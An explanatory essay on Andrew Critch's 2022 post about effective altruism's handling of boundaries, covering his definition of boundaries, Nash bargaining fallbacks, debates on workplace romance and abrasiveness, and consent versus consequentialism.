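# Andrew Critch's «Boundaries», Part 2, on how effective altruism handles boundaries

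## What Critch means by a boundary, and where the post belongs

"«Boundaries», Part 2: trends in EA's handling of boundaries" is an essay that the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published on 6 August 2022 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Critch argues that several habits of the effective altruism movement, some good and some bad, come from a tendency to ignore the boundaries of people and organisations. The essay is the second post in a short sequence and uses the definition of "boundary" from the first. Critch discusses the related topic of consent mostly in the other posts.

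Critch has a doctorate in mathematics from UC Berkeley. By the time he wrote the essay, he had spent about ten years close to the people it describes. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on decision-making, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2015 to 2017, and then joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them, often by giving money or choosing a career. They commonly compare causes by importance (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how much work people are already doing on it) and tractability (whether we can make progress). *Evaluation frameworks*, a post on the movement's forum, lists these three criteria. The careers advice in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*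 uses much the same criteria, with "big in scale" in place of important.

*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* also expresses the test as an equation. Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more dollar buys. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar. The equation has no term for whose problem it is or what standing an outsider has to work on it. If the people concerned resist, that can count only as lower tractability. Critch has roughly this gap in mind when he suggests, in Part 2, that respect for boundaries should be a basic tenet of the movement, either alongside these three or within them.

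### The plan of the sequence

Critch opened the sequence on 26 July 2022 with an index post, *«Boundaries» Sequence*, which laid out a chain of four steps: a missing idea in game theory leads to problems in how effective altruists talk, those problems lead to gaps in some approaches to AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), and the gaps have implications for existential risk. He planned one post per step because he did not hold all four claims on the same basis and wanted readers to be able to dispute each separately. The dates below come from a list of the forum's posts on the subject kept by the pseudonymous LessWrong user Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*.

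| Planned step | Planned form and second home | What Critch published |
|---|---|---|
| A missing idea in the foundations of game theory | Technical; Alignment Forum | Part 1, 26 July 2022 |
| Problems in effective altruist discourse | Non-technical; EA Forum | Part 2, 6 August 2022 |
| Gaps in approaches to AI alignment | Technical; Alignment Forum | Part 3a, 30 October 2022, and Part 3b, 14 December 2022 |
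| Implications for existential risk | Non-technical; EA Forum | Nothing under this heading |

Part 4 seems never to have appeared. The contents page of the *«Boundaries» Sequence* stops at Part 3b, and Chipmonk's list doesn't include a Part 4 either, though it covers posts as late as December 2025. Critch (2022) sketched where it was heading in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, where he wrote that whether AI causes human extinction is very much a matter of whether certain boundaries hold, naming those of the human body and mind and those around physical territory and cyberspace.

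So Part 2 was meant for a general audience, and Critch does not repeat the game theory in it. Someone who found it on the EA Forum would have read the applications without the argument behind them.

### What counts as a boundary

A boundary, for Critch, is a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. He gives six examples:

- a cell membrane;
- a person's skin;
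- a fence around a family's yard;
- a digital firewall around a local network;
- a lasting separation between two social groups;
- a national border.

"Living system" is deliberately broader than "agent". It includes a person without much purpose and a country whose government is internally divided. The layer may also bend, open or move over time.

Critch qualifies the definition: "I don't just mean an arbitrary constraint or social norm." Others must be able to find the separation, and it must not depend entirely on the judgement of the system it encloses. My skin is a boundary in this sense, but a rule that nobody may disagree with me at dinner is only a preference, even if I call it a boundary.

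Norms still matter to Critch's idea of a boundary, because some of them exist to keep living systems apart. He imagines Alex, who would like to hug his boss in a culture where people do not touch each other without consent. The boss's personal space is a boundary, and asking permission is the protocol for crossing it. Boundaries can also keep information private. A woman happy in a new romance keeps the details from her colleagues, in a workplace where people do not discuss such things. A man who has violent thoughts about a friend keeps them to himself, which keeps the friend from feeling threatened.

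These cases don't quite fit the warning. A cell membrane would exist under any customs, but the size of the boss's personal space depends on the culture, so the norm seems to create much of the separation. Critch considered the word "membranes" but kept "boundaries" because it calls social norms to mind. Chipmonk often says "membranes" instead, having seen readers take "boundaries" to mean personal rules. In March 2023 Critch offered a shorter definition, which Chipmonk quotes: the approximate causal separation of regions in a physical or abstract space. That version leaves out both norms and living systems, though the six examples stay the same.

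Critch's definition helps in finding a boundary, but deciding whether to respect it is harder, and for that he needs the argument from bargaining. In the comments under *«Boundaries», Part 1*, one reader asked how he would recognise a spurious boundary, one that somebody drew arbitrarily or wrongly and that others ought to override. The reader gave as examples nearly all software patents, and national borders that do not match what the people living there want. The objection applies to Critch's own list of boundaries, which includes national borders. Another reader added that people say "I'm setting a boundary" to manipulate others.

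### Why bargaining needs a protected fallback

Game theorists describe each player by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the player values it. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. But there are usually far too many equilibria. According to the folk theorems, a very large range of outcomes can be equilibria once players meet repeatedly and build up reputations, or can talk and make commitments. Critch complains that this makes the theory of little use for prediction or advice.

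Bargaining theory narrows the range. John Nash showed in 1950 that a handful of axioms single out one deal between two parties, the one that maximises the product of their gains:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

Here u is what a party gets from the deal, and d is what it gets without one. The two d's together form the disagreement point, and negotiators call each d a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A rival solution, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, also measures gains from the disagreement point, but gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

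Utility theory alone cannot supply that point. The standard axioms, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, determine a player's utility function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A player's preferences therefore don't mark any outcome as zero. The disagreement point sets the zero, and it is a constant in both solutions.

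In real negotiations, what each side is left with if the talks fail often depends on what happened during them. Nash himself wrote about this in 1953. Critch gives the example of a business negotiation in which one side makes an unacceptable threat. The other side may then go to the police instead of simply going home, which would leave the threatener worse off than an ordinary failure. A walk-away price is meaningful only if each party has somewhere safe to go. For many people that place is their home, and norms such as "mind your own business" help to keep it safe.

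Critch proposes using boundaries to identify the fallbacks, by asking what protections exist before the talks begin. If a strong physical boundary separates the parties, each can withdraw behind it and make do with its own resources. If there is none, a social convention may protect a weaker boundary. If there is no convention either, one can ask whether the parties, behind a veil of ignorance about which position each would occupy, would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries.

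A small example shows how much hangs on this. Suppose A and B can share 100 units of money if they agree, and each values money linearly, so that 100 units are worth exactly twice as much as 50. If A takes x, B takes 100 − x. With fallbacks of 0 and 0, the Nash solution maximises x(100 − x), and each gets 50. Now give A a way to hurt B if the talks fail, at no cost to A, that would leave B at −40. B's gain from a deal becomes 140 − x, the solution maximises x(140 − x), and A gets 70 to B's 30. A never has to hurt anyone. Having the power to do so is enough to move 20 units. (The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution shifts less, to about 58 and 42, if neither party can end up with less than nothing in a deal.)

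With fallbacks a and b, A's share under the Nash solution is (100 + a − b)/2, as long as that lies between 0 and 100. A threat therefore benefits A whenever carrying it out would hurt B more than A. If A would lose 20 units by carrying out the threat, A's share would still be 60. Both parties therefore have a reason to invest in the ability to harm each other.

If a boundary that A cannot get through, such as a wall or a reliable court, protects B's fallback, b returns to 0 and each side gets 50. The split is even because the fallbacks are equal. If B's protected garden were worth 20 on its own and A had nothing, B would get 60. Boundaries keep the starting positions fixed, even when those positions are unequal.

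Game theory already had some ways to handle a moving fallback. In Nash's later theory, each player first chooses a threat, and the pair of threats determines the bargain. Applied to the example, this gives 70 and 30 again. So does the "coco" solution of Adam and Ehud Kalai, which Critch mentions as a method that needs no constant disagreement point. Both methods give more to whoever can do more damage. Critch's proposal is best read as choosing a different starting point, one that excludes threats against whatever a boundary already protects. He labels his survey of bargaining theory uncontroversial and his proposal "research ideas", which seems right, since he offers no new axiom or theorem.

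The veil of ignorance is the weakest part of the argument. One long comment under *«Boundaries», Part 1* imagines people bargaining over what a powerful AI should do. Steve believes, as a core part of his morality, that heretics must suffer. Bob, whom Steve considers a heretic, doesn't want to suffer. Steve rejects any fallback that leaves Bob in peace, Bob rejects any that doesn't, and no veil will reconcile them unless it changes who they are. This weakens the hope that everyone would have agreed to the same protections. It is less of a problem for the rest of the argument, because a fallback only has to be fixed, and a barrier that Steve cannot breach protects Bob even without Steve's approval.

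### Whether the idea is new

Critch opened Part 1 by claiming that most formal descriptions of living rational agents leave out the fact that living systems need and maintain boundaries. He made an exception for some recent work on embedded agency, which treats an agent as part of the world it acts in. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit liked the post but objected in the comments that Critch had overlooked a good deal of academic work. Kulveit pointed to the field of autopoiesis, which studies how living things continually produce and maintain themselves, and to Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind active inference, a theory that organisms perceive and act to keep surprise low. Kulveit granted that the idea of boundaries is less common in most of economics and game theory.

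Critch accepted the references but replied that his post was about a concept missing from utility theory and from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory, not about "concepts missing from the mind of all of humanity". Three months later, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, where he gives the formal definition, he moved closer to Kulveit's position. He called his picture of the physical world very similar to Friston's, and noted that a 2022 book on active inference, which Friston co-wrote, divides an organism from its surroundings in a nearly identical way. He disagreed with the book's assumption that organisms minimise a single quantity, since he thinks many of them settle for good enough.

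Even the narrower claim is somewhat too broad. Another reader of *«Boundaries», Part 1* quoted the economist David Friedman's "A Positive Account of Property Rights", which explains civil order by the lines that people expect one another to defend. Friedman does nothing if a neighbour grows ugly flowers, but if the neighbour threatens to dump garbage on his lawn unless he pays a modest tribute, he refuses, even when defending himself would cost more than the tribute. That is already an account of how a recognised boundary keeps a threat out of bargaining. Critch's claim to novelty is safest in the form he gave it in his reply to Kulveit, which concerns the axioms. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions take the disagreement point as given, and their axioms leave out what protects it.

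## What the post says about effective altruism

Critch blames problems in effective altruism on a tendency to overlook boundaries in particular, which he contrasts with a general tendency to break norms. Giving away a tenth of one's income, for example, breaks a custom without crossing anybody's boundary, whereas telling a stranger how to run a charity intrudes on something the stranger was looking after. This thesis is broader and milder than the complaint that effective altruists neglect consent, which is how people often summarise Part 2. Critch argues that members of the movement would have fewer problems and do more good if they made respect for boundaries a basic tenet.

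Critch lists eight trends: expansive thinking, niche-finding, work/life balance, romances at work, social abrasiveness, pivotal acts (major unilateral acts meant to make the world safer), resistance from AI labs, and thought experiments in ethics. He presents some of them as achievements, and none is about consent as such. In a comment on the EA Forum, though, he said he had considered writing about the trade-off between maximising the good unilaterally and preserving "coordination boundaries and consent norms" among many parties.

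### A wider job, and a suitable one

Critch again uses the fictional Alex to explain the first few trends. A "job" here is any set of affairs that Alex is responsible for noticing and handling, so he has several, including office manager, husband and neighbour. Alex thinks about plenty of things outside his jobs but seldom acts on them. He might read about global poverty on the train and feel bad about it, then go to work without doing anything about it.

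Effective altruists gave people like Alex a way to see global poverty as one of their responsibilities. They described it as a problem that an ordinary person could do something about, for instance by donating to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty. Critch thinks this leads Alex both to care about more people and to feel responsible for acting. He calls this expansive thinking and counts it as a benefit, although it comes from the same readiness to ignore the usual limits that he blames for the harmful trends.

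GiveDirectly is an easy case, because the recipients decide how to spend the money. Alex's job grows without shrinking anyone else's. It would be different if he decided that a colleague's research plan was now his responsibility, since the colleague already has that job. Critch doesn't separate problems nobody has taken on from problems somebody has, but the distinction would help him explain why the same habit does good in some places and harm in others. The movement's preference for neglected problems offers only partial protection, because a neglected problem can still lie inside someone else's boundary.

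Niche-finding is the search for a job that suits the person. For any task Alex might take on, Critch asks whether he is competent at it, meaning he can do it well in the eyes of the people it affects, and whether he is vulnerable to it, meaning it could damage his health, wellbeing or ability to function. Ideally, Alex works where his competence is high and his vulnerability is low, so that a mistake doesn't injure him.

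Critch admits that this is standard career advice of the kind 80,000 Hours might give, but he adds attention to vulnerability. Alex might be excellent at handling complaints from grieving customers, and would take that job if he considered only his competence, even though it might keep him awake every night.

### Where work meets private life

As his job changes, work that once suited Alex may start to intrude on parts of his life where he is easily hurt. Critch thinks Alex may then need to set boundaries that keep daily work out of those parts. In his account, the movement in its early years encouraged people to push past the usual limits, and some of them may have given up limits that had kept them well. People began to burn out, and the movement's leaders later tried to talk more about setting boundaries.

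Critch cites two pieces, from 2018 and 2019, as evidence of burnout. They can support the claim that some members of the effective altruism movement burned out, but the cause is harder to establish, because nurses and start-up founders burn out too. To show that the movement's attitude to boundaries made a difference, Critch would need to compare its members with other people who work long hours for a cause, and he doesn't. He hedges his claim with "may have", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger one.

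He is just as tentative about romances at work. An attitude of breaking lots of boundaries may have contributed to the blurring of professional and social life in the movement, or may have arisen from it. Members often dated people they worked with, sometimes despite differences in power that would make the relationship taboo elsewhere. If Alex were single and began seeing a supplier whose invoices he approves, his work and personal life would involve the same person. Critch takes no position on whether people should date those they work with, but says the dispute is about where to draw boundaries between people.

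Six months later, effective altruists were having that dispute in public, after a *Time* article about sexual harassment and abuse in the movement. Some members called for less overlap between work and social life, or for less polyamory. Amber Dawn (2023), a freelancer with mostly EA clients who was dating two other effective altruists, argued against such calls in *In (mild) defence of the social/professional overlap in EA*. Dawn wrote that people who share values will naturally become friends and partners, and that friends who work together trust each other more and try harder.

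Amber Dawn's other argument is about autonomy and would hold even if the overlap did more harm than good. It applies to gentle norms and nudges as well as bans, though many people who dislike bans are comfortable with these. A norm is pointless unless it changes what people do, and if it does, it stops some relationships from ever starting. Amber Dawn sees that loss as the main harm, however mild the penalty.

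Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Consent Isn't Always Enough*, replied with a deliberately favourable case. A grantmaker at a foundation is sleeping with the head of an organisation it might fund. Both understand power dynamics, communicate well and mean well. The relationship still harms other people. Other grantees may feel they should also sleep with grantmakers, and may hide their reluctance so well that the grantmaker sees only enthusiasm. The foundation's donors have reason to doubt the grantmaker's judgement. And if the community accepts such relationships, people with bad intentions have a reason to become grantmakers.

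The couple's consent doesn't settle the matter, because most of these costs fall on people outside the couple. Kaufman concludes that a community may legitimately have norms that go beyond consent, and that the real question is which ones. He says he doesn't know the answer. (He also discloses that his wife works on the Community Health Team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that he had not consulted her.)

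The two posts were closer than their titles suggest. Amber Dawn accepted that roles and relationships sometimes conflict, but thought the role should then change. If a manager and a report fell in love, Amber Dawn would congratulate them and find the report another manager. Commenters on Amber Dawn's post pointed out that a small organisation may have no other manager. One of them, Jack Lewars, imagined a team of five in which the chief executive is dating a member of staff. A new manager would still have to assess their own boss's partner. Lewars thought that hardly anyone wanted to ban relationships, and proposed a written policy under which staff disclose them and the organisation manages the conflicts.

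This debate supports Critch's observation that such arguments are about where to draw boundaries. But the observation settles little, because someone who respects boundaries could take either side. In Part 1, Critch praised "mind your own business" as a norm that keeps people's homes safe. One of the people Kaufman quotes used nearly the same words against the proposed rules, suggesting that critics "consider minding your own business" about what consenting adults do. That view places the boundary around the couple, whereas Kaufman wants to protect the boundary between a person's private life and their power over other people's funding.

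### Abrasiveness

Effective altruists can come across as abrasive, and Critch takes the word literally, as friction between boundaries. He draws on a 2020 post by Stefan Schubert about "naive" effective altruism, which means pursuing the good while overlooking important social or psychological facts. Schubert observes that people feel their projects are their own. They accept some criticism, but if they feel a critic is "invading their territory" too much, they find the critic abrasive and react badly.

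Critch focuses on the word "territory". He argues that, whether or not effective altruists ought to be more polite, the people they annoy were protecting something and felt that someone had entered it.

In the running example, Alex notices that a friend's charity spends its money badly, so he publishes a critique. He considers this part of his newly expanded job, but the friend feels he is interfering with hers.

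Schubert's post only partly supports Critch. It gives three reasons why naive effective altruists get into too many conflicts, and only one involves territory. The others are that they forget that conflict causes stress and reduces future cooperation, and that they are too sure the other person is wrong. All three are errors of prediction. Alex could correct them by forecasting more carefully how his friend will react, without believing that her charity is hers to run. Critch wants boundaries to have a more basic role than that, and Schubert's post isn't enough to support this.

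Critch also mentions "Benign Boundary Violations", a post in which the rationality writer Duncan Sabien argued that harmless violations are healthy for a group. Critch doesn't say whether he agrees, only that nobody could have the discussion without the concept of boundaries. One reader of Sabien's post found that none of the benign violations he listed would feel benign to them, however well they knew the other person.

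### The evidence and the remedy

Critch reports that at least a dozen effective altruists he knows personally had remarked on each of the eight trends. This is reasonable evidence that people had noticed the trends, but weak evidence of how common they were, because his acquaintances are not a representative sample of the movement. It also provides little evidence about what caused them.

Critch's thesis is about why effective altruists break norms. If Critch is right, their lapses should cluster where a norm protects somebody, whereas if they simply cared less about norms than other people do, they would break harmless customs just as readily. One could look for this pattern, but Critch lists only cases that involve boundaries, which fit both explanations.

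Critch says little about what should change, and describes big proposals as beyond the scope of the post. He would like boundaries to have their own place in the philosophy of doing good, distinct from both beliefs and values. His one concrete suggestion, which he introduces with "I'm not sure!", is to replace "tractability" with "approachability" in effective altruism's three criteria. "Tractable" comes from a root meaning to treat, and Critch thinks it encourages people to treat social systems like illnesses. He thinks people have to approach a social system instead, in a way that deals somehow with its boundaries.

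It is unclear how approachability would work in practice. Suppose two projects would each do the same good per dollar in a town, but the residents invited one of them and the other went ahead without asking them. If approachability is just tractability under a new name, the projects still tie, because the estimate of good per dollar already includes any trouble from the residents. Approachability would favour the invited project only if it gave weight to the invitation itself. It would then no longer measure progress per dollar, and effective altruists would need to decide how much good to give up for it, a choice Critch doesn't discuss.

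### Whether readers needed the idea

Part 2 got about 80 points and 15 comments on LessWrong, roughly half as many as Part 1, which had 161 points and 33 comments according to Chipmonk's list. The LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) also released an episode on Part 1 two days after Critch published it. Part 3b got only 72 points, so some of the drop may be because sequels usually get less attention. The post says it is also available on the EA Forum, but an April 2025 list of Critch's posts there doesn't include it.

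One LessWrong reader was interested in the topic but kept "bouncing off" the post. He agreed that something was going on in each example, but he wasn't sure he needed the concept of boundaries to see it. He suggested a "T-shaped" post that would work through one example in depth and connect it to the game theory of Part 1 before running through the others. He thought work/life balance would be a good candidate because it was substantial and not too controversial. Critch replied that he might write such a version someday, but none of the posts he published on LessWrong between late December 2022 and March 2026 appears to be one.

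The bargaining theory in Part 1 suggests how the example might go. Say Alex and his employer have 100 units of benefit to divide between them, through pay, hours and conditions, and the employer's fallback is 0. Alex has a flat, friends and savings that don't depend on the job, so leaving would be worth 40 to him. The Nash solution gives him 70. Now say his manager is also his landlord and his friends are all colleagues. If leaving meant losing his home and friends too, his fallback might drop to 0, and his share of the deal to 50. He would lose those 20 units without anyone threatening him, because his private life would no longer be independent of his job.

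This gives Alex a reason to keep work and home apart even if he never gets tired. It also fits what Amber Dawn concedes, that having friends, partners and work all within the movement made it hard, for a while, to think clearly about its ideas, because leaving seemed to mean losing everything. An economist could reach the same numbers using outside options. Boundaries become relevant when one asks what keeps an outside option safe, and a worked example in Part 2 could have shown this.

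In a later LessWrong thread, another reader called Critch's arguments compelling, then took that back and decided Critch was mostly offering a frame, showing how it worked and hoping the examples would resonate. That describes Part 2 well. A frame can be useful without an argument behind it, but eight examples that resonate don't establish that one tendency caused them all.

A different objection is that Critch uses one word for two things. One commenter asked, "Where is the membrane in 'work/life balance'?" The commenter thought that social boundaries are much like preferences, while membranes are physical or informational separations that a living thing actively maintains. The commenter even doubted one of Critch's standard examples, the lasting separation of two social groups, since the groups may just happen not to talk. A comment under Lakin (2024), *Popular conceptions of “boundaries”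 don't make sense*, gives an example of a separation that doesn't depend on anyone's rules. You can persuade someone to paint the shutters red, but you can't decide for them that they like red better than blue.

Work/life balance is a good test of the objection because Critch describes Alex's boundaries in that case as "socially reinforced constraints". If Alex privately resolves not to answer email after seven, nobody else can find the limit and it depends only on his judgement, so it fails Critch's test from Part 1. If the company shuts down its mail server at seven, the limit passes. Alex's body passes the test regardless of company policy, since he will fall ill if he never sleeps.

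The commenter is right that the line between work and life need not be a membrane. It is often just a rule that protects one. Critch's account of burnout still holds, because Alex is the one who burns out, and he has a boundary in the full sense. But his boundary doesn't determine when work should stop. Seven o'clock may suit Alex, while a colleague with a small child needs to stop at five, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

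## Whether pursuing good consequences overrides consent

The last trend Critch lists is effective altruism's use of thought experiments in ethics. He observes only that many of them involve breaking a norm, often by violating a boundary. In one familiar case, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save several others. This would be illegal, but it would trouble most people even if it were legal, because the surgeon would be cutting into someone without their consent.

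Many readers take Critch to be making a point about consent and consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their consequences. Critch never sets out the argument they have in mind, but a reconstruction would go roughly like this. If only outcomes count, a refusal matters only through its effects. The person who said no may be distressed, may stop trusting others, or may have known something about their own good that everyone else missed. These effects are all finite, so for any refusal, some benefit is large enough to outweigh it.

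Under consequentialism, even many trivial benefits can add up to justify a serious harm. If a headache counts as 1 and a death as 1,000,000, then preventing 1,000,001 headaches would justify killing someone. In *Would a Viable Consent App Create Headaches for Consequentialists?*, Scott Woodcock argues that a perfectly working phone app for recording sexual consent would create a comparable problem for consequentialism.

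An obvious repair is to count the violation itself as part of a bad outcome. This makes overriding a refusal harder to justify, but it also recommends one violation whenever that would prevent two. Common morality often forbids such trades. *Consequentializing Constraints* (Portmore 2021) defines a constraint as prohibiting an act even when the act would stop two or more other people from each doing something comparable. Portmore thinks consequentialists can accommodate constraints if they let each agent rank outcomes differently, so that my killing one person can be worse, from my standpoint, than two killings by strangers. The reconstructed argument therefore works only against consequentialists who use one ranking for everybody, as a comparison of causes by good done per dollar does.

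### Crossing with permission

If the boss in Part 1 agrees to Alex's hug, the hug still enters the boss's personal space, but nobody would object to it. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* generalises this with two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms. (One of them is also called Alex.)

Critch gives each organism a decision rule, which determines the probabilities of what it will do next from the state of its inside and its boundary. Suppose Alex opens its boundary to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Bailey's own decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. If Alex forced the exchange, it would be a violation even if the new DNA helped Bailey survive, because the test doesn't depend on benefit.

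The paramecium test has the advantage of applying to creatures that cannot give explicit consent, but it is too lenient for people. Someone who hands their savings to a fraudster is following their own decision rule, which is working normally on false information. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint is also following their own decision rule. Critch counts tampering with a person's perceptions as a violation when he discusses AI systems, but he would need to add that to the test.

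Critch also points to the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for research on human subjects in the United States. He describes it as required reading for many university scientists and as having legal force. He thinks of science as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and of the report as directly stating how such an intelligence should treat people. The comparison is relevant to consent because medical research can offer enormous benefits to many people at the risk of a small harm to one. The report treats respect for persons as a separate principle from doing good, so even a researcher who expects to save thousands of lives must accept a person's refusal to take part.

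### The electrician

Critch (2022) proposes "scoped consequentialism" in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*. He noticed that contracts often define a job by a scope of work, which combines a goal with a list of what the worker may consider and use in pursuing it. A scoped consequentialist has a goal and a scope, thinks within the scope, and chooses the actions within it that best achieve the goal. Critch places this somewhere between pure consequentialism and rule consequentialism, and thinks it adapts better than a morality of fixed duties.

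Critch gives the example of an electrician. Normally the outside world affects your home only through your decisions, so you are the boundary between the electrician and your home. When you ask for a repair, you open that boundary for one purpose, and the repair becomes a boundary between the electrician and the rest of your life. The electrician may fix the thermostat but may not sneak in later to unplug the living-room heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault.

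Suppose the electrician gets the broken thermostat to email your mother from your account. He has touched only electrical equipment, but the email has nothing to do with the repair. It would still be out of bounds if it asked her to bring wire cutters for the repair, because you never agreed to let him write to people in your name. Critch allows for small trespasses. If the electrician overhears you discussing *Game of Thrones* on the phone and makes a joke about it, you can just laugh.

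One might try to get the same behaviour from a single objective function by attaching a price to leaving the scope. Instead of maximising the goal G subject to the scope, the electrician would maximise

G(a) − λ × V(a)

where V measures how far an action a goes outside the scope and λ is the price per unit. Critch mentions this technique, which mathematicians know as Lagrangian duality, and calls its use here a mistake. He says he will "hopefully" explain why in terms of boundaries, then leaves most of the explaining to the example.

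The example suggests two reasons. The first is that a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty. Say that sneaking in counts as 1 unit outside the scope and λ is 50. An electrician who expects to prevent 60 units of fire damage will sneak in. If λ is raised to 100, he will still sneak in whenever he expects to prevent more than 100 units. In well-behaved problems, some penalty reproduces the constraint exactly, but it depends on what is at stake, and somebody has to set it before knowing that. An infinite penalty would keep him out of the house, but it would also forbid the joke.

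The second reason is that a scope also limits what the electrician thinks about. A penalty on actions leaves him free to work out whether reading your letters would be worth the penalty, and by doing so he is already taking an interest in them.

An agreed scope of work protects only the people who agreed to it, which leaves a gap where effective altruism most needs protection. In Critch's example, the person who agrees to the scope is also the person whose home is at risk. But a donor and a charity might agree on a scope such as "drill wells in this district", and the charity might keep to it scrupulously without anyone having asked the people who live there. To protect those people, Critch has to rely on boundaries directly, as he does elsewhere in Part 3b when he lists ways of doing "too much", including encroaching on someone's privacy or autonomy and moving money from one company to another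 without the permission of the relevant stakeholders. These would be violations no matter who had hired the agent or how good the cause was.

### What consequentialists can say in reply

Critch's one example of a thought experiment comes from *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an August 2022 argument for restraint by two consequentialists, Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author. A side constraint is a limit on what one may do to others that holds even when breaking it would bring better results.

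In one thought experiment, you choose between two excellent surgeons in a city that is short of organs. Andrew would never murder a patient for their organs, because he finds murder abhorrent. Bob would never do it either, but only because the risk of discovery is too great, both for him and for the reputation of consequentialism. Most people would prefer Andrew. He would have to abandon his whole morality to become dangerous, whereas Bob would only have to misjudge the risk, and he might even be right that this time nobody would find out. Bob would do more good if he had more patients, so he has a consequentialist reason to become like Andrew, at least about murder.

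The post is about murder and lying, but its argument extends easily to consent. Patients tell a doctor less, and put off seeing him, if he might overrule them. The argument holds only if other people can see one's motives to some extent and their trust is worth more than the good one forgoes. The self-modification must also be close to irrevocable, or others will expect a clever enough argument to undo it. The post concludes only that the right amount of self-modification is probably more than none.

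Readers asked why Bob shouldn't just pretend. The answer in the comments was that people are fairly good at detecting pretence. Others doubted that Bob could change himself at will, just as someone persuaded by Pascal's wager that believing in God is beneficial may still be unable to believe. One reader found the idea off-putting and compared such consequentialists to charismatic sociopaths. Another pointed out that Derek Parfit had covered the point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

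A larger limitation is that the argument from trust assumes what the post's summary calls "a society of peers". Bob's patients can go to Andrew, but the villagers in the well project can't choose another charity. The charity does need its donors' trust, but they may never hear that anyone objected. Trust therefore gives consequentialists a good reason to respect a refusal from people who can take their business elsewhere, and much less reason to respect one from people who can't.

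Rule consequentialism, which covers more people, holds that an act is right if it follows rules that would have good effects if everyone followed them. A rule that let people override a refusal whenever they felt sure of the benefits would have bad effects, because people are often confident but wrong. In Part 3b, Critch originally wrote that the EA Forum calls this view "integrity for consequentialists". Daniel Filan corrected him in the comments, saying that, as he understood it, the main post on that subject recommends choosing actions that would have good consequences if people knew you were going to choose them. Critch then removed the sentence.

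A rule consequentialist worries about the mistakes people would make, while someone with integrity in Filan's sense worries about how people would react, even to an agent who never made mistakes. Together, these views rule out most secret overriding of consent. But Cotton-Barratt and his co-author suspect that someone who values integrity only for its results may later come across an argument for making an exception, which is also the weakness of Bob's restraint.

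These replies all protect consent indirectly. Christopher Meacham (2022), in *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent*, builds it into the moral theory itself. Meacham starts with a parent who could work overtime to buy their child a birthday present. The overtime would lower the parent's wellbeing from 10 to 8 and raise the child's from 10 to 11. The total would fall from 20 to 19, so utilitarianism forbids the overtime, which seems absurd.

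Meacham's solution is that an act is permissible if it comes out best once we disregard some amount, possibly none, of the losses of people who consent to it. Ignoring the parent's loss from overtime gives a total of 10 + 11 = 21, so the parent may work overtime or stay at home. Some philosophers had proposed letting people ignore only their own losses. But if a willing partner also loses 2 units, that proposal forbids the overtime, because the total is 29, against 30 for staying at home. Meacham's solution lets us ignore the partner's loss too, since the partner consents, so the total is 31 and the overtime is permissible.

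Consent counts only if the person is informed, competent and free from coercion, which rules out consent obtained by fraud or at gunpoint. But refusal doesn't necessarily make an act wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 10 units, and you could take 2 from Ann, who refuses, and give 3 to Ben. Ann's loss counts in full, but the total still rises from 20 to 21, so the theory permits the transfer, and requires it unless Ben agrees to go without. The theory therefore gives a defender of boundaries only half of what they want, because consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, but refusal only means that the loss counts in the total.

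A commenter on Part 3a challenges Critch more directly, arguing that boundaries coordinate people so well that we have started to value them for themselves, like people who found cars so useful that they never got out of them, and that this has made us lonely. A baby starts with no boundary from its mother and acquires one over years, a dying person gradually loses theirs, and two people stuck in a tiny closet cannot have much personal space. The commenter would ask which boundaries are effective "given our situation and our goal" rather than treating any as fixed in advance.

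This is right about how boundaries change, but even in the closet, each person can ask before leaning on the other. The difficulty is the word "our". People who share a goal can redraw their boundaries together, which already involves consent. The question of consent arises when people have different goals, and a boundary that one side may redraw to suit its own goal doesn't protect the other side. Such a boundary also couldn't provide the fixed fallback that Critch's bargaining argument needs.

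### Hard cases

The reader who asked Critch about spurious boundaries gave a harder example than software patents. If a new political system arose that was hundreds of times richer than the United States and clearly more democratic, would its leaders have any reason to ask the old powers for consent or to recognise their borders? A consequentialist can say that it depends on how much good the change would do, but the leaders would be judging their own system, and most conquerors have thought well of their own institutions. A defender of consent can answer that the people inside the border matter more than the government that drew it. The border is an obstacle if those people want to join, but the new system's wealth doesn't settle whether it should absorb them against their will.

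In the comments under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a May 2023 post on LessWrong, one commenter argued that no single rule about boundaries could be enough for ethics, because it is easy to find cases where intruding is right and holding back is wrong. The commenter's first example was surgery. Another participant replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, which Critch's distinction between crossing and violating a boundary also implies.

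Surgery is a harder case when the patient refuses because he lacks information. Meacham imagines a medic who finds a man from an isolated tribe bleeding to death. The man has never seen modern medicine and won't let the medic put a needle in his arm, though he would if he understood that it would save him. Meacham thinks most people will feel torn between going by the man's actual consent and going by the consent he would give if informed, and he leaves both options open. The second option saves the man's life, but an overconfident altruist would also prefer it, since almost anyone who overrides a refusal believes the other person would agree if they understood.

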